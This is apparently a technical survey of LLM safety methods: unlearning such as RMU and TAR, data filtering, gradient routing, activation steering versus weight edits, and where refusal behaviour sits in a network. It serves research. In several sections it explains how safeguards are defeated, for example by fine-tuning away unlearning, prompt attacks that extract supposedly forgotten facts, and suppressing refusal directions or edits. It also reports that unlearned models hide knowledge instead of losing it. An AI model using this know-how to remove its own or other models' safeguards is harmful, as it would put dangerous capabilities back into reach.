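RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a widely used method, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the 3,668 WMDP questions. It trains the model to produce a meaningless activation whenever it reads text on the dangerous subject:

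$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\text{orig}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

The vector $u$ is a random direction of length 1, chosen once, and $c$ sets how far along it the activation should go. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, the target activation at the chosen layer is (6, 8) for every dangerous passage. A passage whose activation starts at (3, 1) contributes 9 + 49 = 58 to the loss, and training reduces that contribution. The later layers then receive much the same vector for every dangerous passage, so they get little information about what the passage says. The second term keeps activations for ordinary text where they were.

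The formula concerns only what the model computes when it reads dangerous text, so the knowledge can stay in the weights. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that much of the method's effect comes from filling the residual stream with junk. Removing the junk restores a large part of the model's dangerous knowledge but not all of it, so RMU also seems to have a deeper effect.

In other work cited by Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods. Ten examples about something else can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been hidden in the model.

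### Hidden answers

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity, as part of their November 2026 study. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026). In the usual test, a model picks one of four lettered answers to a question. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

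This is strong evidence that a low score doesn't prove forgetting, but it doesn't establish how much each model still knows. A model can sometimes recognise the most plausible of four answers without knowing the subject, and ranking an answer first is easier than writing working instructions. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also warns that multiple-choice tests may not show what an unlearned model writes when it answers freely.

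The models seemed to hide their knowledge in two ways. In some, cybersecurity text acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the model's internal computation. These models did best on the usual test. Others apparently computed the answer partway through the network, then suppressed it close to the output. They did this by strengthening neurons that are active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50. In some models, suppressing certain answers depended on only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons. Such a safeguard has a specific location, even though the training that produced it could change weights throughout the network.

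TAR was among the methods that suppressed answers near the output, with some neurons strengthened several hundredfold. It can do this and still resist fine-tuning because it rewards a model for giving the simulated attacker useless predictions, which the model can do without losing the knowledge. So resistance to fine-tuning is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed from the weights.

Researchers can also overestimate how much a model still knows. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, because a model fine-tuned on dangerous facts may have learned them again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger largely avoided this problem in a 2024 study. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on other facts that the first set did not reveal. The models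 recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the original knowledge must have survived.

### Forgotten authors

An attacker may not need the weights to recover what a model has supposedly forgotten. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 30, 2026) describes a study that used only prompts. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, who report the study in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct facts about 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make it forget two of them with four unlearning methods, including RMU. Because these authors are invented, the model could have learned about them only from this training.

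Three of the methods did very well on *forget quality*, the usual measure of how closely a model's behaviour resembles that of a model that never saw the two authors. They scored between 0.92 and 1.00, and RMU scored 0.77. Gupta and colleagues then had another language model write and revise prompts to draw the information out. These attacks succeeded between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning, so unlearning made little difference. Simply translating the questions into seven other languages revealed little, at about 3%, but the researchers measured those leaks differently.

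There is some reason to doubt the exact success rates. An AI judge scored how much of the reference answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 out of 1 counted as a success. When a person checked ten responses, the judge was right about seven. Two of its three errors were wrong answers counted as leaks. One supposedly recovered fact in the paper, that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, is also easy to guess. Testing a model that had not been trained on information about the two authors would show how much of the success rate comes from guessing.

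The experiment may overestimate how well unlearning works, because it tested facts added in a separate round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that such tests can make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining. Dangerous knowledge in a real model comes mostly from pretraining, often from many overlapping documents. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no standard test yet reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting.

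### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers who can't reliably remove knowledge from a trained model can try to keep it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out documents that could help someone misuse biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities.

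Step counts from different studies are only roughly comparable, since a step can process a few examples or a few hundred. But 10,000 steps is far more than the several hundred that independent tests found for tamper-resistant unlearning. This is because an attacker who fine-tunes an unlearned model may only have to uncover knowledge, while one who starts from a filtered model has to collect that knowledge and teach it to the model. This is still possible, and the effort depends on how much suitable text the attacker can find.

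Developers can also filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that its filtered models were ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method. The filtered models also learned to refuse better than models trained on unfiltered data, contrary to a common worry that a model has to know about a danger to recognise and refuse requests about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes curating training data as the state of the art for keeping modified models benign.

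The main practical drawback of filtering is that it has to happen before the most expensive stage of training. A developer who later discovers a gap in the filter can't fix it without training again, and a company with a finished model can't use the method. Sorting billions of documents is also costly and prone to mistakes. A chemistry textbook, for example, may be valuable to students but contain a few passages that would help a poisoner. Filtering is better suited to rare facts than to general skills, because attacking a computer system takes mostly the same programming ability as repairing one.

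### Confining knowledge to removable weights

*Gradient routing* keeps the dangerous documents in the training data but controls which weights they can change. The developer reserves part of the network for the dangerous subject before training begins. When the model trains on a document labelled as dangerous, only the reserved weights change. After training, the developer deletes those weights.

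Suppose a network has one general weight and one reserved weight, and training on a passage about a pathogen would normally change them by 0.5 and 0.3. Routing blocks the change to the general weight and keeps the change to the reserved one. Ordinary passages change the general weight as usual. Setting the reserved weight to zero after training should then remove what the model learned about pathogens and little else.

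This deliberately puts dangerous knowledge in reserved weights, so that the developer can remove it before an attacker gets the model. It may also handle unlabelled or mislabelled documents better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to represent a subject, training on later passages about it may mostly change those same weights, even if the passages have no label.

*Selective gradient masking*, a 2025 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, developed a version of this approach. Restoring the removed abilities took seven times as much retraining as it did after traditional unlearning. But traditional unlearning sometimes fails within a few dozen retraining steps, so a sevenfold increase may not be enough to deter a determined attacker.

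Anthropic and researchers from AE Studio have since tested a related design, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). GRAM adds a separate compartment to the model for each category of dual-use knowledge. A developer could train one model and offer several versions of it, perhaps one with the biology compartment for vetted laboratories and one without it for everyone else. Training a separate filtered model for each group would cost far more. Anthropic says the results are preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model, and is unsure whether it ever will.

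### Information supplied in the prompt

*Deep Ignorance* found that its filtered models could still use information about biological threats when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that the better a model is at learning from its context, the more easily a user can reintroduce knowledge removed by unlearning.

A user who has to supply the information must first find it and recognise that it is correct, which may stop a novice. An expert with the right papers could still get the model's help interpreting them, planning the work and correcting mistakes, because these tasks depend on general reasoning that the developer wants to keep. A company that hosts the model can also screen the material the model reads.

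## Whether changing activations differs from changing weights

A model may give the same answer whether a user puts a missing fact in the prompt, which changes only the model's activations, or a developer trains the fact into the model, which changes its weights. Some researchers conclude that steering and fine-tuning are the same operation. If so, developers can use steering experiments to predict the effects of editing weights, and the choice between the two methods is mostly a matter of convenience. The argument is strong for a single matrix and for small changes, but weaker for whole safeguards.

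### Three ways to change one matrix

Suppose a feed-forward block has two neurons and writes to a stream of two numbers. Its output matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column is one neuron's output vector. If the neurons' activations are (2, 1), the block adds 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 2) = (3, 2) to the stream.

An operator who steers by adding (0.5, 0) after the block gets (3.5, 2). A developer can instead store (0.5, 0) as a *bias*, a constant that a layer adds to its output for every input. Both methods give the same result for any activations, because each adds (0.5, 0) regardless of what they are.

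Suppose the operator halves the second neuron's activation, from 1 to 0.5. The block then adds 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (2.5, 1). A developer gets the same result by halving the second column of the matrix, from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1). A developer can also edit the stored numbers to get the same effect as holding a neuron at a constant value, by setting its column to zero and adding the constant times the old column to the bias.

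LoRA starts from the weights, but its effect is also an addition to the activations. Let

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

LoRA adds $BAh$ to the output, where $h$ is the matrix's input. For $h$ = (2, 1), $Ah$ is 1 and the addition is (1, 0). For $h$ = (1, 1), $Ah$ is 0 and LoRA adds nothing. The addition always lies along (1, 0), so rank-one LoRA amounts to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the input.

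Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write all of these changes as one formula:

$$h_{\text{next}} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. Fine-tuning can change both the matrix and the bias $b$, LoRA changes the matrix by $\Delta W = BA$, and a steering vector changes only the bias. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, fine-tuning adjusts up to about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, and steering adjusts 4,096.

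Turning a steering vector into a bias is harder in practice because many models have no biases. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found none in 13 of the 18 models it studied. Where an attention block has biases, changing one is a poor substitute for steering, since the change's effect on the block's output varies with the input. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, state that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights. This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' account only if a developer may not add parameters. Anyone can add a bias to a model, but the software that runs the model then has to support it.

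### Small changes to a whole block

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend the argument from one matrix to a gated feed-forward block. A gate vector $w$ reads the stream $x$ by taking their dot product, and a change to either one alters the reading:

$$w \cdot (x + \Delta x) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \Delta x, \qquad (w + \Delta w) \cdot x = w \cdot x + \Delta w \cdot x$$

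Shifting the stream $x$ and editing the gate vector $w$ change the reading $w \cdot x$ by the same amount whenever $w \cdot \Delta x = \Delta w \cdot x$. This condition depends on $x$, so two changes that match on one request may differ on the next. For example, a gate vector of (1, 0) and a stream at (2, 1) give a reading of 2. An operator can raise it to 2.5 by adding (0.5, 0) to the stream, and a developer can do the same by changing the gate vector to (1.25, 0). If the stream is at (−3, 1) on another request, the original reading is −3. The operator's shift raises it to −2.5, while the developer's edit lowers it to −3.75.

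The shift therefore has to vary with the input to imitate a weight change on every request. It also has to produce the right value in all of the block's neurons at once, which may be impossible because a block usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions.

Adila and colleagues calculate the effects of both kinds of change to *first order*, which means treating the block as a straight line near its current activations. The two results have the same form except for one term, which comes from changes to the neurons' output vectors. No shift before the block has a matching term, so they steer after the block instead, and they include the part of the stream that bypasses it. Their rule, applied at every layer, is

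$$h' = h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are thin matrices that they train, and $\phi$ is an optional curved function, which they left out of the main tests. Those tests covered commonsense reasoning, maths and a task with long lists. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points, with the share of parameters trained in the column headings:

| Model | Trained rule (0.04%) | One constant vector per layer (0.003%) | LoRA (0.41–0.45%) |
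|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.7 | −4.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.9 | −3.4 | +0.8 |

The rule that came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters is much closer to LoRA than to the refusal direction. It multiplies each activation by trained matrices, so the change it makes depends on the input. Steering with a constant vector, which is what most people mean by steering, did noticeably worse, even though Adila and colleagues trained those vectors too.

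They acknowledge that the equivalence is local and may not hold for large changes. Their experiments also don't separate the benefit of steering after the block from the benefit of steering at every layer. None of the tests measured refusals or resistance to jailbreaks, so they are only indirect evidence about safeguards.

### Where the equivalence stops

Even for simple blocks, steering and fine-tuning can do different things. Suppose a stream has one number, $x$, and a block adds $x$ to it when $x$ is positive and adds nothing when $x$ is negative. The block turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 alone. A developer wants to keep the 4 but change the −2 to −1. Changing the block's output weight can't do this, because the block contributes nothing at −2. Steering that halves the stream after the block turns −2 into −1, but it also turns 4 into 2. Using both works, because with an output weight of 3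 instead of 1, the block turns 2 into 8, and halving gives 4.

In a full-sized model, other layers might make up for what one block can't do. Still, Adila and colleagues found that training weights and a steering rule together often matched or beat either method alone when they forced the two to change activations in different directions. Without that constraint, the two mostly learned the same thing.

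A rule that acts only on some inputs is harder to reproduce by changing weights. CAST adds its vector only when a request resembles known harmful ones, so a tiny difference between two requests can determine whether it adds the full vector or nothing. A fixed change to one matrix and its bias can't switch on and off like this, because its effect changes smoothly with the activation. The model's own gated neurons can approximate this switching, since their gates let some inputs through and nearly block others. A developer could therefore train a similar rule into the weights, but that takes more than storing a vector.

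Runtime steering can also use calculations that have no simple equivalent in one layer's weights. *WAQS* (2026) discusses steering directions from probes. A linear probe gives the same direction for every input, so an operator can compute it once. A curved probe's direction depends on the current activation, so the software has to recompute it for every token, which slows the model.

### Weight steering

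Developers can also steer in the space of weights. In *task arithmetic*, they subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and treat the difference as a direction:

$$W(s) = W_{\text{base}} + s\,(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

At $s = 1$ this gives the fine-tuned model, at 0.5 a weaker version, and at −1 a model moved the opposite way. So the strength of a weight change can be adjusted, as it can in activation steering. But it is easier to change an added vector between two requests than to rewrite a matrix.

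Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn such weight changes into ordinary steering vectors. They calculate how quickly a layer's activations would change as the strength of a LoRA update rises from zero, then average this rate over many inputs to get the steering vector.

In the LoRA example above, averaging loses the difference between inputs. The update added (1, 0) for one input and nothing for the other, so the average is (0.5, 0). Adding that constant vector gives the first input half the intended push and also pushes the second, which LoRA left alone. If the first request were harmful and the second harmless, the safeguard would be weaker and the model would over-refuse more.

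A second error comes from treating the update's effect as linear. Kunda and colleagues prove that this error is at most a constant times $s^2$, so doubling the strength $s$ can quadruple its worst case. Despite these errors, their vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods. This suggests that training weights can be a good way to find steering vectors.

### Direct comparisons

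Xu and colleagues compared weight changes with activation changes in one layer of each of two models. They fine-tuned a single output matrix, trained a LoRA update, trained one steering vector, and computed another by difference-in-means. All four methods followed similar curves as their strength increased. The model's preference for the target trait rose steadily and then levelled off, while its ability to write coherent and relevant answers was best near zero strength and then declined.

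The results at the chosen strengths were less uniform. Each table cell gives accuracy on a personality test, then an AI judge's rating of power-seeking from 0 to 4. Higher figures mean the method produced the target behaviour more successfully.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50%, 1.87 | 50%, 2.24 |
| Fine-tuning one matrix | 100%, 3.50 | 97%, 3.53 |
| LoRA | 100%, 3.41 | 99%, 3.05 |
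| Trained vector | 97%, 3.30 | 97%, 3.58 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 53%, 2.95 | 55%, 3.17 |

A trained vector did about as well as trained weights, but the difference-in-means vector barely beat chance in the personality test. The method of finding the change mattered more here than whether the researchers applied it to weights or activations. Xu and colleagues caution that they explored little safety-critical content.

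Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, did test safety. They first compute a steering vector, then look for the attention heads and neurons whose average output points most strongly along it or against it. They strengthen the first kind, weaken the second and leave the rest alone. Each edit has the form

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat{v}\,\hat{k}^{\top}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the steering direction, $\hat{k}$ determines which inputs trigger the edit, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. For a single neuron, this adds a multiple of $\hat{v}$ to the output vector. Suppose the output vector is (1, −1), $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0) and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The new output vector is (1.5, −1). When the neuron's activation is 5.3, the edit adds about 2.7 along the steering direction, and when it is −0.4, the edit subtracts 0.2. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount both times.

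Under two kinds of jailbreak, the edited Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 88% of harmful requests and the edited Mistral-7B-Instruct refused 73%. Sun and colleagues also compared the edits with three runtime steering methods, holding scores on maths, programming and commonsense tests equal. They report an average safety advantage of 17.2% over the best steering method, though contrastive activation addition came close to the edits on Mistral.

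This seems to be partly because the edits respond selectively to inputs. When Sun and colleagues changed the edits so that nearly every input triggered them, Llama still refused 88% of harmful requests, but its average score on the other tests fell from 28.0% to 21.8%.

This comparison doesn't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations, because the edits differ from the steering methods both in being stored in the weights and in treating components and inputs selectively. A program that added the same amounts to the same components at runtime would produce the same answers.

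Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples of the desired behaviour from the data they used to build their steering vectors. Full fine-tuning increased refusals but often caused over-refusal and sharply reduced general capability, especially in Mistral. Rank-one LoRA had almost no effect. All three methods change weights, but their results differed from one another about as much as they differed from the results of steering.

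### Storing a steering change in the weights

The most important remaining difference is that anyone who downloads a model can leave out a vector added to the activations at runtime. Storing the change in the weights removes this difference, because the safeguard is then part of the downloaded file.

Glass and colleagues store a change by amplifying what a matrix already writes along a direction $d$ of length 1:

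$$W' = W + a\,dd^{\top}W$$

With $d$ = (1, 0) and $a$ = 0.5, a matrix that used to add (2, 1) to the stream now adds (3, 1), but one that used to add (0, 1) still does, because there was nothing along $d$ to amplify. Adding a constant vector would have changed both outputs. This kind of edit can therefore strengthen a behaviour the model already has, but can't create a new one. Sun and colleagues' edits amplify in the same way, with a separate strength for each component.

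A change stored in a model's weights can still lose its effect when the model is trained further. Glass and colleagues edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to give shorter answers, then fine-tuned every weight on general instructions. The edit cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and after fine-tuning the average rose to 69. In one model, SOLAR 10.7B, the effect disappeared completely.

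They also tested edits that suppressed refusal. Further training removed 69% of these edits' effect on average, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. Across all their experiments, including some with reinforcement learning, further training reversed less than 1% of the edit itself, so the models were evidently producing the old behaviour in another way.

A developer therefore has to test the model's behaviour after each round of training, because a stored safeguard can stop working even if the edit is still present. Glass and colleagues recommend runtime steering where it is available, because the operator can recompute the vector after fine-tuning. None of this training was meant to remove the edits. Someone who wants to remove a stored safeguard can train against it directly, so storage alone doesn't make it resistant to tampering.

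### Comparing methods by their practical properties

Since the mathematics doesn't determine which method to use, Ostermann and colleagues compare them by eight practical criteria. Four of these matter most for the choice between weights and activations. *Reliability* means that the change behaves stably on inputs similar to those used to develop it, and *specificity* means that it leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. *Compute efficiency* is how little compute it takes to make and run the change, and *reversibility* is how easily someone can undo it. In the table, "mixed" can also mean that there is too little evidence.

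| Method | Reliability | Specificity | Compute efficiency | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| LoRA | Good | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Steering by differences between activations | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Steering with trained interventions | Good | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Steering with sparse autoencoders | Mixed | Good | Poor | Good |

These ratings summarise published work rather than a new experiment. Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive", and some seem too high for safeguards. The researchers rate steering by differences as specific partly because one study found a loss of only 2% to 4% on a knowledge test. But a knowledge test doesn't measure over-refusal, which was severe when Sheng and colleagues steered every request and when O'Brien and colleagues steered with a sparse autoencoder feature.

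LoRA gets the same rating for reversibility as steering, even though it changes weights, because reversibility depends on whether the change is stored separately from the model. An operator can remove a LoRA update kept in a separate file as easily as a steering vector, but not after merging the update into the model and discarding the original weights.

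## Whether safety has a definite location in a network

Developers have to choose which weights or activations to change. For Llama-2-7B-chat alone, researchers have traced refusals to about 0.5% of the rows and columns in its weight matrices, to under 3% of its individual weights, to three attention heads and to nine middle layers. These findings could all be correct, because damage at any of several points might stop a model from refusing, but they can't all identify the only place where safety is located.

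If safety has no definite location in a network, a developer who freezes one proposed safety region during fine-tuning may leave much of what refusals depend on free to change.

### Three conditions for a safety region

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, set three conditions for a safety region. *Reliability* means that changing the region changes how safe the model is. *Locality* means that changing it does not affect the model's other abilities. *Convergent identifiability* means that different sets of harmful requests identify the same region, as they should if the region is a property of the model rather than of the data used to find it. Earlier studies had tested reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergent identifiability.

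Li, Su and colleagues ran four published search methods on ten datasets of harmful requests each. One dataset came from the original study, and the other nine were samples from a larger public collection. To compare the ten regions, they divided the number of components in all ten by the number in at least one, which extends the Jaccard index to ten sets. A score of 1 would mean that the regions were identical. They then repeated the calculation without the components that also ranked highly for ordinary instructions:

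| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Without ordinary-task components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | LoRA weights | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | LoRA weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The overlaps for SNIP and Wanda vary partly because the regions differ in size. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat, the overlap was 0.29 for the top 1% of weights and 0.42 for the top 9%.

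The 0.01 figure for Mistral may be weak evidence about safety. NLSR trains a new LoRA update for each dataset, and many different pairs of matrices $B$ and $A$ have the same product. Two training runs could therefore change the model in much the same way and still lead to high scores for different weights.

Li, Su and colleagues tested the method for finding safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues proposed in 2025, with mixed results. Activations for harmful and harmless questions began to diverge at about the same depth in all ten datasets. But they could not reproduce the exact boundaries of the safety layers, which depend on how often a model refuses harmless questions when a block of layers is amplified. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so they used GPT-4, whose judgments agreed closely with a human's. With new sets of alarming but harmless questions, refusals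 in Llama 2 peaked for blocks ending at several different layers between 16 and 29. The depth at which a model begins to represent harmful and harmless questions differently therefore seems stable, but the set of layers that controls refusal does not.

Li, Su and colleagues also tried datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or violence. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning gave regions that overlapped more (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). For safety neurons, similarity in meaning was only weakly correlated with overlap (0.12 to 0.28). The SNIP and Wanda test compared just five kinds of harm, or ten pairs, so some of these correlations could be due to chance.

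### How much a low overlap proves

A ten-way overlap of 0.28 sounds like strong evidence against a fixed region, but the measure is very strict. As an illustration, suppose $n$ regions of equal size share a fraction $c$ of their members and have nothing else in common. Their overlap is

$$\frac{c}{c + n(1-c)}$$

The overlap score falls as more datasets are added, even if the shared core stays the same. If ten regions share 80% of their members, the score is 0.8/(0.8 + 2), or about 0.29, although it would be 0.67 for any two of them. With 100 regions, it would be 0.04.

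The regions that Li, Su and colleagues compared share far more weights than chance would produce. If ten regions each contained a random 1% of the weights, the chance that a given weight was in all ten would be $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. Even in a model with 7 billion weights, the ten regions would almost certainly have none in common.

The score also doesn't determine the size of the core, because members outside it may appear in several regions or in only one. If ten regions of equal size have an overlap of 0.28, the core could make up anywhere from about 30% to 80% of each region.

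Two other results are stronger evidence against a fixed safety region. One comes from adding the datasets one at a time, using the safety-neuron method on Llama 3. The last dataset lowered the overlap by 3.3% when it came from the same collection as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it was the one from the original study. In the illustration above, adding the tenth region lowers the score by about 7%, whichever region it is. The differences between regions therefore depend on where the harmful requests came from and are not just random noise.

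The other result is that overlap fell after Li, Su and colleagues removed the components that matter for ordinary instructions. For safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose the ten regions contained 100 different neurons, 62 of them common to all ten. Removing 55 of those 62 would leave 7 common neurons out of 45, an overlap of 0.16. If neurons outside the 62 were also removed, even more of the 62 would have to be removed to reach the same overlap. So nearly nine-tenths of the neurons common to all ten datasets must also rank highly for ordinary instructions. The same calculation gives at least 82% for each of the other three models.

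So there seems to be a common core, but most of it is not specific to safety. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' finding that switching off the safety neurons did little damage to knowledge and maths. The explanation may be that the importance score measures how much a neuron changes a layer's output, and a neuron can change the output a lot even if the model doesn't need it to answer correctly.

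### Directions in weight space

A safety region could also be a set of directions in weight space, each combining small changes to many weights. A search for individual weights or neurons might then give unstable results even if the directions were stable. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this possibility on five Llama and Qwen models.

They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, as Safe LoRA does, and ranked the directions in each matrix by how much alignment had changed the weights along them. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update along the top-ranked directions. If those directions were specific to safety, this should preserve much of the effect of harmful training but little of that of maths training.

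The percentages below, calculated from the published scores, show how much of the full update's effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions:

| Model | Maths gain, alignment directions | Maths gain, random directions | Rise in harmfulness, alignment directions | Rise in harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13–17% | 39% | 20–24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19–20% |
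| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two small models, the alignment directions roughly doubled both effects compared with random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions, whether it teaches maths or harmful behaviour. Llama 2 7B fits that conclusion less well. Its alignment directions preserved over three times as much of the harmful effect as random ones did, but only slightly more of the maths effect. The two larger Qwen models show a similar tendency. The shares are approximate because the published maths scores are rounded to whole percentage points, but they are consistent with part of the alignment change mattering more for safety than for maths.

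Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on maths data mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the alignment directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness and maths ability together, so they could not filter out only the harmful part. The results were similar when they worked on single layers, and when they trained a model for safety with DPO. If this holds generally, repairs like Safe LoRA's may work largely by limiting how much of the customer's training takes effect.

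They then looked for safety directions elsewhere in the weights by comparing the updates. In the aligned models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. If there were a shared safety region, the harmful update should have been most similar to the alignment update. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the maths and harmful updates both started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which could make them similar whatever the training data.

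*Safety at One Shot* (2026) found contrary evidence in the gradients, or proposed weight changes, that come from training a damaged model on examples of refusal. Gradients from different examples lay in a narrow set of directions, and the gradient from a single general example approximated that from a whole batch. So two datasets could select different weights and still push the model in nearly the same direction. However, most refusals use similar words, so some of this agreement may come from learning to write "I'm sorry" rather than to recognise harm.

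*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, an older study from 2024 based on synthetic data, also found that safety training makes a small and specific change. It slightly altered feed-forward weights so that unsafe inputs moved toward the *null space* of those weights (the inputs that a matrix turns into zero). As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, and jailbreaks worked when their activations were closer to the safe cluster. This doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues' main result, because a small change can still affect directions that the model uses for other tasks.

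### What shared activations can hide

Ponkshe and colleagues found the same lack of separation in activations. They recorded activations for a set of maths problems and two sets of harmful prompts, then compared the main directions in each. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems.

This test could easily miss a refusal direction. Suppose activations for harmful and harmless requests both vary along the same 500 directions, and differ consistently along only one more. An overlap score across all 501 directions would be close to 1, even though a probe could use the extra direction to tell the two kinds of request apart. Probes do separate them well in many models. So the test is evidence against a large group of directions reserved for harmful content, but not against a single direction that separates harmful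 requests from harmless ones.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works. They object to the further assumption that a direction which controls refusal in one version of a model is specific to safety and will still control refusal after more training.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues found that suppressing one direction in activation space stops most refusals. This is the best-known evidence that safety has a simple location there. It shows that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one.

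Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others. Instead of averaging activations, they used training to find directions with two properties: adding more of the direction makes refusal more likely, and suppressing it stops refusals without changing answers to harmless requests. They then looked for a whole *cone* of such directions:

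$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The vectors $b_1$ to $b_N$ are at right angles to one another, and every combination of them with non-negative coefficients should also control refusal. For example, if (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both control refusal, then (0.6, 0.8, 0) should too, but not necessarily (1, −1, 0). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Larger Qwen models seemed to support cones with more dimensions. The directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions rose, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

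Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers can mix them. Suppose the stream is at (2, 1), and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving (2, 2). If an experimenter sets the first number to zero before that layer, the stream stays at (0, 1), so the second number ends up as 1 instead of 2 even though the experimenter changed only the first. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference between refusal directions in real models.

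They therefore used a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if suppressing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed, though each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and suppressing four or more had a larger effect than suppressing the usual refusal direction. Combining the usual directions from several layers brought no such gain. The independent directions therefore seem to capture different parts of refusal.

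A search like this could find directions that change the output when someone manipulates them but play no part in normal use. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text added to a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, so inputs can at least affect it. They note that they optimised every direction toward the same target answers, so they may have missed others.

When several directions control refusal, an operator can use any of them to increase refusals, but a developer who protects only one leaves the others exposed.

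### Recognising harm and refusing

Some of the apparent disagreement over where safety is located may come from treating two signals as one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

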